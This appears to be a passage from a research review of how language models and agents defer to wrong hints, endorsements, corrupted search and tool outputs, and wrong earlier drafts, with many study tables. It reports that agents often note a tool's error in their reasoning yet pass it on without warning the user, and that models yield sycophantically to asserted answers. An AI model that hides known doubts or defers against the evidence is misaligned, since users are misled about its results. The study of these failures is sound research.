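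Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested 14 open models on about 42,600 short factual questions and phrased the user's opinion in 21 ways. Models responded almost identically to "I am an expert in this area" and "I am not an expert in this area", and average accuracy changed by at most two percentage points. Telling the model that the user would evaluate its response, or asking it not to let the user down, also made little difference.

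But the two studies varied the expertise of different people. In the framings that Seo and colleagues call expertise, users describe themselves. Seo and colleagues tested outside experts separately, and "An expert in this area said the answer is X" lowered accuracy by 16 points when X was wrong, the second largest drop of all 21 phrasings. This agrees with Ravikiran and Vohra, whose expert was also a third party. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested 11 models on mathematical, legal and medical problems, with endorsers at four levels of expertise. As the level rose, models followed wrong endorsements more and became more confident in the wrong answers.

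An outside expert is persuasive, but users gain little by calling themselves experts, possibly because a user who knew the answer would have less need to ask. It is less certain how much of the outside expert's effect comes from the credential itself. Ravikiran and Vohra used one sentence per source, and their expert and majority sentences differ in more than expertise. In Ni's experiment, the organiser, who had no credential, did as much damage as the professor. Mammen and colleagues, who used graded levels of expertise, provide the best evidence that expertise itself matters.

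The largest drop in accuracy in the study by Seo and colleagues came from the wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" With a wrong X, this cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. The prompt has already stated what "we" think, so repeating X is a literally correct reply. When the second sentence was "What do you think the answer is?" instead, accuracy fell by at most 16 points. Much of the effect therefore probably comes from the changed question rather than from a feeling of shared identity.

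### An earlier solution in the prompt

A model's prompt may also contain text that supports its own answer, such as a solution it wrote earlier in the conversation. Ni tested how such text changes the effect of a note, using 100 "boundary" questions that Qwen3.5-27B had answered correctly in three to five of the seven screening attempts. The model first answered each question without a hint. Ni then asked again, with or without that first solution in the prompt, and added a note that read "Another participant says the answer is" followed by an option. Some notes also included an argument, which was false when the option was wrong and true when it was right.

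| Text before the note | Yield rate, bare claim | Yield rate, with argument | Correction rate, bare claim | Correction rate, with argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.6% | 40.2% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| Model's own first solution | 1.9% | 20.5% | 23.3% | 71.4% |
| Same solution, attributed to another participant | 1.0% | 16.1% | 44.8% | 80.0% |
| Model's own first answer, without the reasoning | 8.4% | 30.9% | 43.9% | 89.7% |

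Showing the model its own first solution almost eliminates the harm from a bare wrong claim. But it also cuts the correction rate from 80.2% to 23.3%, because it protects wrong solutions as well as right ones. Part of that drop is unrelated to the note, since the model was also less likely to correct itself without any hint when it could see its wrong solution (8.5% against 21.4%). After allowing for this, corrections by a bare note still fell by about 40 points, with a wide margin of error (15 to 64 points) because few first answers were wrong.

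The solution protected right answers just as well when Ni attributed it to someone else, so the protection seems to come from having a worked case for one answer in the prompt rather than from the model defending its own work. The reasoning also helped against a false argument, where the first answer alone gave about 9 points less protection.

When the model sees its own earlier solution, its selectivity score for bare claims falls from 53 to 21 points, while its score for notes with arguments barely changes, from 55 to 51. Bare claims, true or false, then mostly stop changing its answer, but a good argument can still correct it. A developer who keeps an agent's earlier work in the prompt to help it resist stray claims should therefore include reasons with any corrections.

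These results have the same limits as Ni's others. The protection against false arguments is also less certain than the protection against bare claims. When Ni kept only the questions whose answer keys had passed the audit, the estimate for the model's own solution fell from 16 points to 10, and the margin of error included zero.

### Separate signals for sources and users

Models may follow sources and users through the same internal process, in which case training them to resist one should help them resist the other. Kumar and Chopra tested this by looking inside open models. Each layer of a model represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called an activation. This list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space may correspond to something about the text, such as the presence of a source. Kumar and Chopra looked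 for two such directions, one for sources and one for users.

1. They gave the model the same questions in three forms: with no hint, with a verified source naming a wrong answer, and with a self-described expert user naming the same wrong answer.
2. They recorded the activations at one layer and one position in the text, and averaged them for each form.
3. They subtracted the no-hint average from the source average to get a source direction, and from the user average to get a user direction. They scaled both to length 1.
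4. While the model answered, they removed one direction from its activations. If *h* is the activation and *v* the direction, the new activation is *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which keeps everything except the part along *v*.
5. They removed each direction from both kinds of prompt and counted how often the model still gave the wrong answer.

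If a single process handled both kinds of hint, removing either direction should reduce both kinds of deference. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of wrong answers.

| Model | Source direction removed, source prompts | Source direction removed, user prompts | User direction removed, source prompts | User direction removed, user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −69.6 | −16.8 | −10.8 | −41.6 |
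| GPT-OSS-20B | −77.5 | +8.4 | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −64.3 | −37.2 | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing a direction mainly affects deference to the kind of hint it was built from. In OLMo-3.1, this is true only of the user direction. Removing it leaves deference to sources unchanged, but removing the source direction reduces deference to users at least as much as removing the user direction does. As a control, the researchers removed a direction associated with the model's general role as an assistant, which changed almost nothing in these three models.

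The result is puzzling because the two directions are nearly parallel. In GPT-OSS their cosine similarity is 0.995, where 1 means identical. Removing the source direction therefore leaves only about a tenth of the user direction's length, yet the model followed users slightly more. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly encode that somebody has endorsed an answer, and that a small remaining part encodes who. They did not isolate the two parts, so this is a conjecture.

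A second experiment gives stronger evidence because the researchers fixed its settings before testing it on 512 new questions. They averaged activations over the words of the hint, subtracted the average for user prompts from the average for source prompts, and removed what the two kinds of prompt had in common. Adding the result to a prompt's activations makes them more like those for a source, and subtracting it makes them more like those for a user, without changing the prompt's text.

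Shifting source prompts towards "user" reduced deference by 11 points in Qwen3.5, 31 in GPT-OSS and 19 in OLMo-3.1. This closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt. Shifting user prompts towards "source" raised deference by similar amounts. The effect held for three wordings, and when the hint came before the question instead of after the options.

The method did not work in two of the five models. In OLMo-2, removing the assistant direction reduced deference to sources as much as removing the source direction did, so the experiment could not separate the two. In Gemma-4, the direction tracked whether an endorsement was present but gave almost no control over the answer. For the other three models, the evidence supports two kinds of deference that overlap but respond to different signals. Training a model to defer less to its users may therefore leave it just as likely to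 follow a bad search result. Removing the source direction is not yet a remedy, because Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the model could still benefit from correct sources.

### Attention heads that carry the suggested answer

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model through which a hint affects its answer. They studied attention heads, which pass information from earlier words in the prompt to the word being processed. They used four kinds of misleading hint on multiple-choice questions. In the first, a user suggested a wrong option, and in the second, the prompt made it look as if the model had already chosen one. The third added a fact that concerned a wrong option but had no bearing on the question, and the fourth was a worked example with the wrong label.

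For each question where a hint had changed a right answer to a wrong one, researchers ran the model with and without the hint. They then repeated the run with the hint, but replaced one attention head's output, just before the answer, with that head's output from the run without the hint. If the right answer came back, that head had helped to carry the hint. Replacing the outputs of the eight most important heads together restored 69% to 92% of the right answers in three models, while replacing those of eight random heads restored at most 8%. In the two models tested across kinds of hint, heads chosen without using one kind still restored 60% to 98% of the answers lost to that kind.

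These heads form during pretraining rather than when models are trained to please people. Copying their earlier weights back into a finished model barely changed how often it followed hints. Most of the base models also followed hints before any fine-tuning when the prompt was plain text. Fine-tuning one on about 200 ordinary assistant replies, none of which contained hints, made it follow hints in a chat as well. A final stage of reinforcement learning then strengthened the effect in 12 of 13 comparisons, usually by a few percentage points.

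Models could still have separate signals for sources and users. Gupta and colleagues did not compare the two, and a model could use the same heads to pick up the suggested option from either while other signals determine how much weight it gets. Their result applies mainly to multiple choice. When models wrote free answers, replacing the heads restored only 16% of the lost answers in one model and 7% in another, which was barely better than chance.

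Gemma-2-2b, a small model, often follows a hint even when the user says it is almost certainly wrong. When a user wrote "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong" and then named a wrong option, the model chose that option 71% of the time, compared with 14% without the hint. Gupta and colleagues weakened such effects by reducing the model's attention to the hint. Cutting attention to a tenth removed 75% of the harm done by a plain wrong suggestion, but also 76% of the benefit of a correct one. In effect, the change made the model less responsive to all hints, but no better at distinguishing correct hints from wrong ones.

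Letting a model reason before it answered helped it resist wrong claims more when it could calculate the answer. Reasoning reduced how often Tulu-3-8B yielded to them from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions.

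## Wrong search results and tool outputs

An agent requests its own hints when it searches or calls a tool to help with a task, which may make it less likely to check the results. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving 14 models three tools and corrupting the tools' outputs.

### How the tools were corrupted

The agents used web search to answer 418 questions from FreshQA, a set that labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. They wrote their own queries, and another model rewrote the results to support a fixed wrong answer. In the main condition, the wrong answer was plausible, such as the name of a former German chancellor. In another, it was the answer to an unrelated question, so the results named "11" as the chancellor. In a third, it was an invented name, such as Teslan Fengrave. The model also removed the correct answer from the results, so the agents could not find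 it by searching again.

The second tool was a sub-agent, another model to which the agent hands part of its work. The sub-agent summarised a paper or a novel in five sentences, and the agent never saw the source text. The researchers replaced one main claim in the summary with a false one. For example, the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, described the Transformer as using convolution instead of attention. In a second version, they kept every true claim and added a false one.

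The third tool ran code for 300 arithmetic problems. If the code printed the number *o*, the agent saw either

*o*′ = *s* × *o* × *r* or *o*′ = *s* × *o* ÷ *r*, with *r* = 1 + *p*/100.

Here *p* sets the size of the error and *s* is +1 or −1, so half of the results had the wrong sign. If the correct result is 250 and *p* is 20, then *r* is 1.2 and the agent receives 300, 208.333, −300 or −208.333. In the main condition *p* lay between 1 and 100, so the number at most doubled or halved. In a second condition *p* went up to 10,000.

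### How often agents passed on the error

The table gives averages over the 14 models for the main condition.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The agents noticed some errors. They adopted 68.0% of the plausible wrong search answers, but only 36.9% of the invented ones and 12.6% of the unrelated ones. Even 12.6% is high for answers as clearly wrong as "11" to a question about a chancellor.

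Some of the agents' trust in search was reasonable, because every result supported the same wrong answer. The agents adopted that answer most often for facts that change quickly (76.6%), where a model's training data may well be out of date. But they also gave up 53.9% of their correct answers about facts that never change. All 14 models initially answered correctly that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several then switched to Albert II, a monkey that reached space earlier but did not orbit.

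The arithmetic errors are harder to excuse because the models could solve most of these problems themselves. They adopted 13.0% of the corrupted sums, 42.7% of the products and 57.1% of the logarithms. GPT-OSS-120B adopted about a fifth of the corrupted sums and every corrupted logarithm. Across the models, 56.3% of wrong results with the correct sign were adopted, compared with 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. The models seem to inspect results quickly and catch the visible mistakes.

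Errors lowered accuracy more when agents needed two tools. In one test, six models had to find a literary fact, look up its value in a table and use that value in a calculation. Their accuracy was above 98% when both tools worked. It fell to 26.2% when the sub-agent and the code executor were both corrupted, and to 19.8% when search and the code executor were both corrupted.

The highest rates came from questions about long texts that the agent could read only through a sub-agent's report. When one decisive sentence in the report was false, seven models adopted the error 94.7% of the time. This is less alarming given that the report was the agent's only evidence. The override rate was 91.9%, but the models scored only 40.3% on these four-option questions without the report, so many of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

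Yang and colleagues also ran four stronger models on 90 of the search questions.

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These models override fewer of their correct answers than the other 14 do on average, but they still override more than a third. The samples are too small to rank them. For example, Claude Sonnet 5's override rate could be anywhere from 14% to 55%. Yang and colleagues finished in September 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and they did not test Gemini 4. It is therefore unknown whether the newest models handle corrupted tools better.

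### The same number from a tool and from a user

For six of the models, Yang and colleagues also put the corrupted content directly into the prompt, as something the user had found or as background under the heading "Context".

| Content | Adopted from a tool | Adopted from the user | Adopted from "Context" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
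| Calculated numbers | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

For search results and summaries, it made little difference whether they came from a tool or the user. But the models adopted a wrong number 40.2% of the time when it came from the code executor and almost never when it came from the user.

The models were about 97% accurate when the user's number was correct, compared with 86% when they had no number, so they were not simply ignoring the user. They used correct numbers and rejected wrong ones, as models that check should in a two-sided test. They could evidently have checked the tool's numbers too.

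It is less clear why they didn't, because the comparison changes more than the source of the number. With the executor, the instructions told the model to use the tool, which a model may take to mean that it no longer has to do the calculation itself. When the number came from the user, the model had no tool to call. Still, the result shows that a test that pastes wrong numbers into a prompt can make a model look far safer than it is as an agent.

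### Noticing an error and still passing it on

Nearly every model called the code executor more often when its output was corrupted than when it was correct, which suggests that the models detected a problem. But repeating the calculation could not confirm the error, because the executor applied the same error to every call for a given problem. An agent that got 300 instead of 250 would get 300 again. A better test would be to run a sum with a known answer, such as 2 + 2, which the same error would turn into 4.8.

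The reasoning traces give more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues had another model read the final reasoning in runs where the agent gave the corrupted answer. The two Qwen models below expose their full traces.

| Model and tool | Questions the tool's output | Mentions the correct value | Warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, code | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0 of 355 runs |
| Qwen3-235B, code | 96.0% | 64.2% | 12 of 173 runs |
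| Qwen3-30B, search | 49.9% | 17.6% | 1 of 731 runs |
| Qwen3-235B, search | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0 of 670 runs |

In most of the runs where these models reported a wrong number, they had already written down the right one but did not use it. Similarly, the models in Wang and colleagues' study recognised that a passage did not apply and still chose the option it supported.

These percentages cover only runs that ended in the wrong answer, so they don't show how often a doubt led to a correction. The count of doubts also includes remarks about rounding and formatting. For GPT and Gemini models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, and even these were often unavailable. Doubts about the executor appear in 4.1% of GPT-5.4-mini's readable summaries, but the summaries may have left out others.

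Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained corrupted search or code results included a warning about them. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, and without it the figure is 1.5%. A user who sees only the final answer would therefore almost never learn that the agent had doubts.

### A wrong answer beside good evidence

The corrupted search results never included the correct answer, whereas a real search often returns good and bad pages together. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a University of Waterloo thesis, tested six models on health questions. Documents written to mislead could push the share of correct answers close to zero, but including a single helpful document among them substantially improved the results.

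Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, studied models' own wrong answers. They used BrowseComp-Plus, 830 questions that require combining several documents from a fixed collection. Four open models first answered without any documents. The researchers then put each wrong answer back into the conversation and asked the question again with different passages. This gave 1,843 pairings of a model with a question it had got wrong.

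They stated the wrong answer in three ways. In two of them, the answer came from the model's earlier turn, which was either hedged ("My best guess is…") or confident ("The answer is…"). In the third, the user insisted on the answer and asked the model to confirm it. The table shows how often the models repeated a confident wrong answer with each set of passages.

| Passages | What they contain | Repeats the wrong answer |
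|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 95.2% |
| Neutral | Related text with neither the right answer nor the wrong one | 81.8% |
| Partial | Relevant documents that do not state the right answer | 53.2% |
| Complete | Relevant documents, including one that states the right answer | 9.1% |

The first three figures leave out replies in which the model gave no single answer. This makes little difference with complete passages, because almost every reply to them gave a single answer.

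Most models could therefore correct their own mistake when shown the right answer. The average of 9.1% comes mainly from Nemotron. The next table shows, in percentage points, how the wrong answer affected each model's accuracy with complete passages.

| Model | Repeats a confident wrong answer | Accuracy change, confident earlier answer | Accuracy change, insisting user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.1% | 0.0 | −3.5 |
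| Gemma-4-31B | 0.6% | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.0% | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 27.5% | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Both gpt-oss and Nemotron did worse when the user insisted on an answer. Nemotron mostly gave in, repeating the user's answer in 49.1% of its replies. gpt-oss repeated it in only 4.7% but more often declined to answer. Of the 67 correct answers that gpt-oss lost, 19 became the user's answer and 34 became refusals, which an adoption rate would not count. The user had asked gpt-oss to confirm a claim, so some of these refusals may only mean that it could not confirm the claim.

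A wrong hint can also lead a model to give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have sensibly said "I don't know". Gemma declined to answer 383 questions when given neutral passages and no hint. When the conversation included its own confident wrong answer, it repeated that answer on 160 of those questions.

The complete passages make this test easy in one respect, because a model can often copy the answer from them, but they don't always contain every step needed to prove it. Pagadala and colleagues also took only one reply in each condition. Nemotron was less accurate than gpt-oss even without a hint, answering 73.2% of the questions correctly with complete passages, compared with 94.9% for gpt-oss.

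### Where a search loses the right answer

Pagadala and colleagues had Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search the collection for evidence themselves, with or without the model's own wrong answer in the conversation. On 100 questions, including the wrong answer raised the share of replies that gave it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron.

The search records show different problems for the two models, not just different degrees of misplaced trust. In all 21 of Nemotron's replies that repeated the wrong answer, the search had not found a page with the right one. Among Qwen3.5's ten, the page appeared in the results eight times, but the agent opened it only three times. In many of these cases, then, the agent never saw the full page that could have corrected it.

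The researchers then intervened at different points in the search, using 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. In one condition, they placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first results. Each cell below gives the figure for runs without the wrong answer in the conversation, followed by the figure for runs with it.

| Model and condition | Page appears in the results | Agent opens a decisive source |
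|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, ordinary search | 44%, 44% | 24%, 32% |
| Qwen3.5, page placed first | 100%, 100% | 40%, 36% |
| Nemotron, ordinary search | 42%, 31% | 19%, 8% |
| Nemotron, page placed first | 100%, 100% | 38%, 46% |

The agents usually didn't open the page even when it was at the top of the list. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of relevant pages they found by 8.6 percentage points, but raised their accuracy by only half a point, well within the margin of error.

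In another condition, the researchers put the decisive passage directly in the agent's instructions. This raised accuracy over ordinary search by 57 points for Qwen3.5 and 26 points for Nemotron. Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs. Nemotron did so in only 21 of 52, although it had answered 89% of the same questions correctly from the same passages when it had no search tool.

Nemotron's remaining problem was failing to stop searching. In 19 runs it had the decisive passage from the start but kept searching until it reached the limit of 20 rounds, then returned nothing. Of its 26 answers that the scoring program could read, 21 were right. The samples are small, but they show why a wrong final answer is weak evidence that an agent trusted a bad hint. The agent may instead have failed to find the evidence, open it, use it or finish.

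### True statements that mislead

A search result can mislead a model even when it contains no errors. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, in Farsi and English. Each question comes with an explanation that supports the right answer and a true hint that points towards a wrong one.

One question asks which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. The answer is Switzerland. The hint that he married a German student in 1931 is true but misapplied, because she was his second wife.

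The table gives average results for nine models in English. The Farsi results were very similar.

| Text added to the question | Chooses the right answer | Chooses the hinted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 22.7% |
| Correct explanation | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| True but misleading hint | 22.8% | 67.1% |

The last figure is far above the 29.3% in Wang and colleagues' test of misapplied passages, where the models could answer the questions unaided and the passages made the mismatch explicit. In *TruthTrap*, the models could answer fewer than half of the questions unaided. The prompt also introduced the hint with the words "Here is a piece of information", which suggests that the hint is relevant, and required the models to reply with only an option number.

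GPT-4o seems to resist misleading hints best, with 44.0% accuracy after one in English. However, Shafiei and colleagues report identical accuracy, in all ten subject categories, for GPT-4o in Farsi with no hint, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error. The pattern holds without GPT-4o, since accuracy in English fell from 58.3% to 24.5% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and from 53.0% to 17.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

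The researchers also showed the models each hint by itself and asked whether it was true. DeepSeek-V3 called only 35.5% of the English hints true, yet it chose the hinted option 77.4% of the time, so it was plainly not using its judgement of truth to decide which hints to follow. That judgement would not have helped much, because all the hints were true and the model needed to check whether they answered the question.

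When the prompt contained both the explanation and the misleading hint, the stronger models easily told which to trust. In English, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 98.5% with both, about the same as with the explanation alone. The hint lowered the weaker models' scores even though the right evidence was in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 98.5% to 81.8%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 92.9% to 57.3%. These models are all old by the standards of late 2026, and the study did not let them reason before answering.

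### Text that only distracts

Some retrieved text is useless rather than wrong. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added such text to questions from 11 existing tests of retrieval, reasoning, tool use and social behaviour. They used a random document, an unrelated chat, or a "hard negative", a passage that a model writes to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows results for Gemini-2.5-Pro on four of the tests.

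| Test | No added text | Random document | Unrelated chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME25) | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 84.4% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Questions across several documents (MultihopRAG) | 84.0% | 81.0% | 82.8% | 33.0% |
| Shop customer service with tools (TauBench) | 74.8% | 70.4% | 40.0% | 25.2% |

A random document contains no suggested answer to the science questions, so the 12-point drop on them cannot come from trusting a hint. Some of the harm in any test with wrong documents may therefore come from the extra text itself.

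Hard negatives lowered scores most on tasks where the model had to pick out the relevant passage, and very little in mathematics, where it could work out the answer from the question. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, as its score on the same maths problems fell from 76.0% to 41.4%.

Lee, Jo and colleagues report that performance drops by up to 80%, but that figure is for one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and depends on how they averaged the 11 scores. They used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down, and this model scored 0.8% on one tool-use test. With an ordinary average, the drops are smaller but still large, at about 45% for this model and about 29% instead of the reported 38% for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

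Giving the models tools such as a retriever and a calculator improved their results on clean questions but worsened them on noisy ones. The researchers attribute this to agents trusting their tools too readily and carrying early mistakes into later steps. The two-tool experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests the same.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Lee, Jo and colleagues found that models reasoned longer and became less accurate the more closely a distractor resembled the question. A confusing distractor could cause both the longer reasoning and the errors, so testing whether longer reasoning itself causes errors requires changing the amount of reasoning while keeping the prompt the same.

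Zhao and colleagues tested two small models on their 6,828 school science questions, with the models' reasoning, or "thinking mode", switched on and off. The table shows the models' accuracy with different notes.

| Notes added | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Hunyuan-7B, off | Hunyuan-7B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 96.2% | 70.1% | 83.1% |
| One misleading | 76.2% | 79.9% | 69.7% | 71.2% |
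| Two misleading | 74.9% | 77.0% | 63.6% | 62.5% |
| One helpful, one misleading | 85.8% | 93.0% | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that thinking amplifies the harm from misleading notes, and accuracy does fall further with thinking on. One misleading note lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 16 points with thinking and 10 without. But the model started from a higher score with thinking on, and was still more accurate that way after the misleading note. Only Hunyuan-7B with two misleading notes was less accurate with thinking than without, by about one point.

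A false note cancels most of the benefit of thinking. A model that reasons carefully from a false definition will reach a false conclusion. Adding a helpful note restored much of the benefit, probably because the model could then compare the two notes.

Thinking also helped with corrupted tools. Yang and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3 in versions with and without it.

| Model | Search adoption | Search override | Sub-agent override | Code override |
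|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, no thinking | 81.9% | 75.2% | 21.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 63.1% | 38.5% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | 75.7% | 66.4% | 21.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 57.7% | 44.1% | 22.7% | 17.0% |

Thinking helped both models keep many more of their correct answers after a corrupted search or calculation, but it did not help them keep correct claims when a sub-agent's summary was false. An agent cannot check a summary against a document it never received, whereas it can redo a calculation in its reasoning.

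## Wrong earlier solutions and drafts

Unlike a bare hint such as "The answer is B", a worked solution gives a model a method and intermediate results as well as an answer, so the model can reject the answer and still reuse the steps behind it. Suppose a draft for the triangle problem uses a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the law of cosines, then adds 25 + 64 + 40 incorrectly to get 119 and a side of 10.9. A model that corrects the sum to 129 but keeps the plus sign gets 11.4, which is still wrong.

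Models often see wrong drafts when developers have them revise their own attempts or combine the answers of several models, and when coding agents reuse saved solutions. In Ni's experiment, including a model's own solution in the prompt made its wrong answers harder to correct and its right answers harder to overturn.

### What a wrong draft costs

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave wrong drafts to 11 reasoning models. They used four sets of competition maths problems, two sets of multiple-choice questions, a code-reasoning test and the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. The drafts were real failed attempts by the three open models that did best on each test, with the reasoning traces removed. The researchers kept only problems that these three models solved some of the time but not always.

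Each model answered every problem 16 times without a draft, then 16 times with one wrong draft and 16 times with two. The prompt instructed the model to go through each draft step by step, label it "Correct" or "Incorrect", and write a full solution, reusing any sound ideas.

On 132 science questions from GPQA, one wrong draft lowered the accuracy of the eight open models by 7 to 30 percentage points, and a second draft lowered it further for all but one. GPT-5, which the researchers tested only on maths, lost at most about six points, but the drafts it was given came from weaker models, whose mistakes may have been easy to spot. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro also lost little, but six of their twelve scores are identical, so some may be transcription errors.

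The losses would be smaller on ordinary problems. GPT-OSS-20B solves 73% of the full 2024 AIME, an American school competition, but only 52% of the ten problems the researchers kept. The other maths sets are also small, with 13 to 21 problems each.

GPT-OSS-20B was among the models that wrong drafts hurt most. The researchers also tested it with correct drafts.

| Maths problems | Wrong draft | No draft | Correct draft |
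|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.5% | 51.9% | 73.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8% | 51.9% | 73.6% |
| HMMT 2024 | 13.3% | 40.2% | 70.3% |
| HMMT 2025 | 20.5% | 58.6% | 76.8% |

The extra text alone cannot explain why wrong drafts hurt performance, because correct drafts also add text and they help. But the model judges drafts poorly, failing about a quarter of the time even when given a correct solution.

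These figures suggest what happens when the model keeps revising its own work. Let *x* be the share of its drafts that are correct, *t* its accuracy after a correct draft and *w* its accuracy after a wrong one. The accuracy of the next round is then

*xt* + (1 − *x*)*w*.

On AIME 2024, this gives 0.519 × 0.731 + 0.481 × 0.175, or about 46%, down from 52%. Further rounds bring accuracy towards *w*/(1 − *t* + *w*), about 39%. The calculation assumes that all problems are equally hard and that the model's own drafts affect it as the test drafts did. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy did fall over successive rounds of revision, whereas a majority vote over independent attempts improved it.

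### Asking the model to verify, or telling it the draft is wrong

The researchers removed the instruction to verify to see whether it had protected the models. In another version, they kept the instruction, stated repeatedly that the draft's final answer was incorrect, and told the model not to copy it. Each figure is the accuracy with one wrong draft, except in the "No draft" column.

| Test and model | No draft | Draft, no instruction | Told to verify | Told it is incorrect |
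|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 42.3% | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 53.0% | 48.5% | 40.0% |
| HMMT 2025, Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 67.6% | 65.5% | 77.1% |
| HMMT 2025, Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 40.8% | 36.9% | 42.9% |
| GPQA, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0% | 26.7% | 16.9% | 32.1% |
| GPQA, GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2% | 38.2% | 35.7% | 44.1% |
| GPQA, Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 39.4% | 49.4% | 64.9% |
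| GPQA, Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.2% | 54.9% |

Telling the models to verify the draft did not reliably protect their accuracy. The instruction raised the Nemotron and Qwen models' scores by 8 to 17 points on the two multiple-choice tests, but GPT-OSS-20B did worse with it on seven of the eight tests. Cheng and colleagues point out that verifying a draft makes the response longer, which may itself lower accuracy.

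Telling the model that the draft was wrong worked better for some models. Nemotron-32B recovered nearly all of its lost accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B, however, did worse on all four maths sets when told that the draft was wrong than when it had to judge the draft itself.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of general multiple-choice questions, five of the six models scored higher with a draft marked incorrect than with no draft, probably because ruling out a tempting option makes the question easier. In open-ended maths, knowing that one number is wrong rules out only one of many possible answers.

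The researchers also looked at only the replies in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. This selection favours the models, since it leaves out the runs where they missed the error. Nemotron-7B then did better on HMMT 2025 than without a draft (72.1% against 63.1%), but GPT-OSS-20B still scored only 33.9%, compared with 57.2% on the same problems without a draft.

### How similar the new errors are to the old ones

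The Game of 24 made it possible to measure what the models took from a draft. The player must combine four given numbers with the basic arithmetic operations to make 24, using each number once. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where branches meet. The tree edit distance between two attempts is the smallest number of points that must be added, removed or relabeled to turn one tree into the other.

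For example, with the numbers 1, 4, 7 and 8, a wrong draft might be (8 − 4) × (7 + 1), which makes 32. The correct solution (8 − 4) × (7 − 1) is at distance 1 from the draft, because only the plus sign changes. Another correct solution, 8 × (7 − 4) × 1, takes several changes. A small distance is therefore a sign that the model borrowed from the draft, but its answer may still be correct.

The models' attempts were closer to the draft when the models had seen it than when they had not. This was still true when the prompt called the draft incorrect or no longer invited the model to reuse sound ideas, and it was generally true even in replies that had rejected the draft. The borrowing did not always do harm, since GPT-OSS-20B solved 79.0% of the puzzles after rejecting the draft, about the same as without a draft.

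Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to reuse a draft that it judged correct and to start over otherwise. On AIME 2024, its accuracy after a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%. But its accuracy after a correct draft fell from 73.1% to 50.6%, about what the untrained model scored with no draft. On the other maths sets, accuracy rose by only 2 to 7 points after a wrong draft and fell by 25 to 28 points after a correct one. The training seems to have taught the model to discard drafts more than to check them.

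### One correct solution among many wrong ones

In *Algorithmic Thinking Theory*, Bateni, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro one correct solution mixed with up to 12 wrong ones. They used two AIME 2025 problems that the model solved only occasionally, shuffled the solutions, and made 30 calls for each number of wrong solutions.

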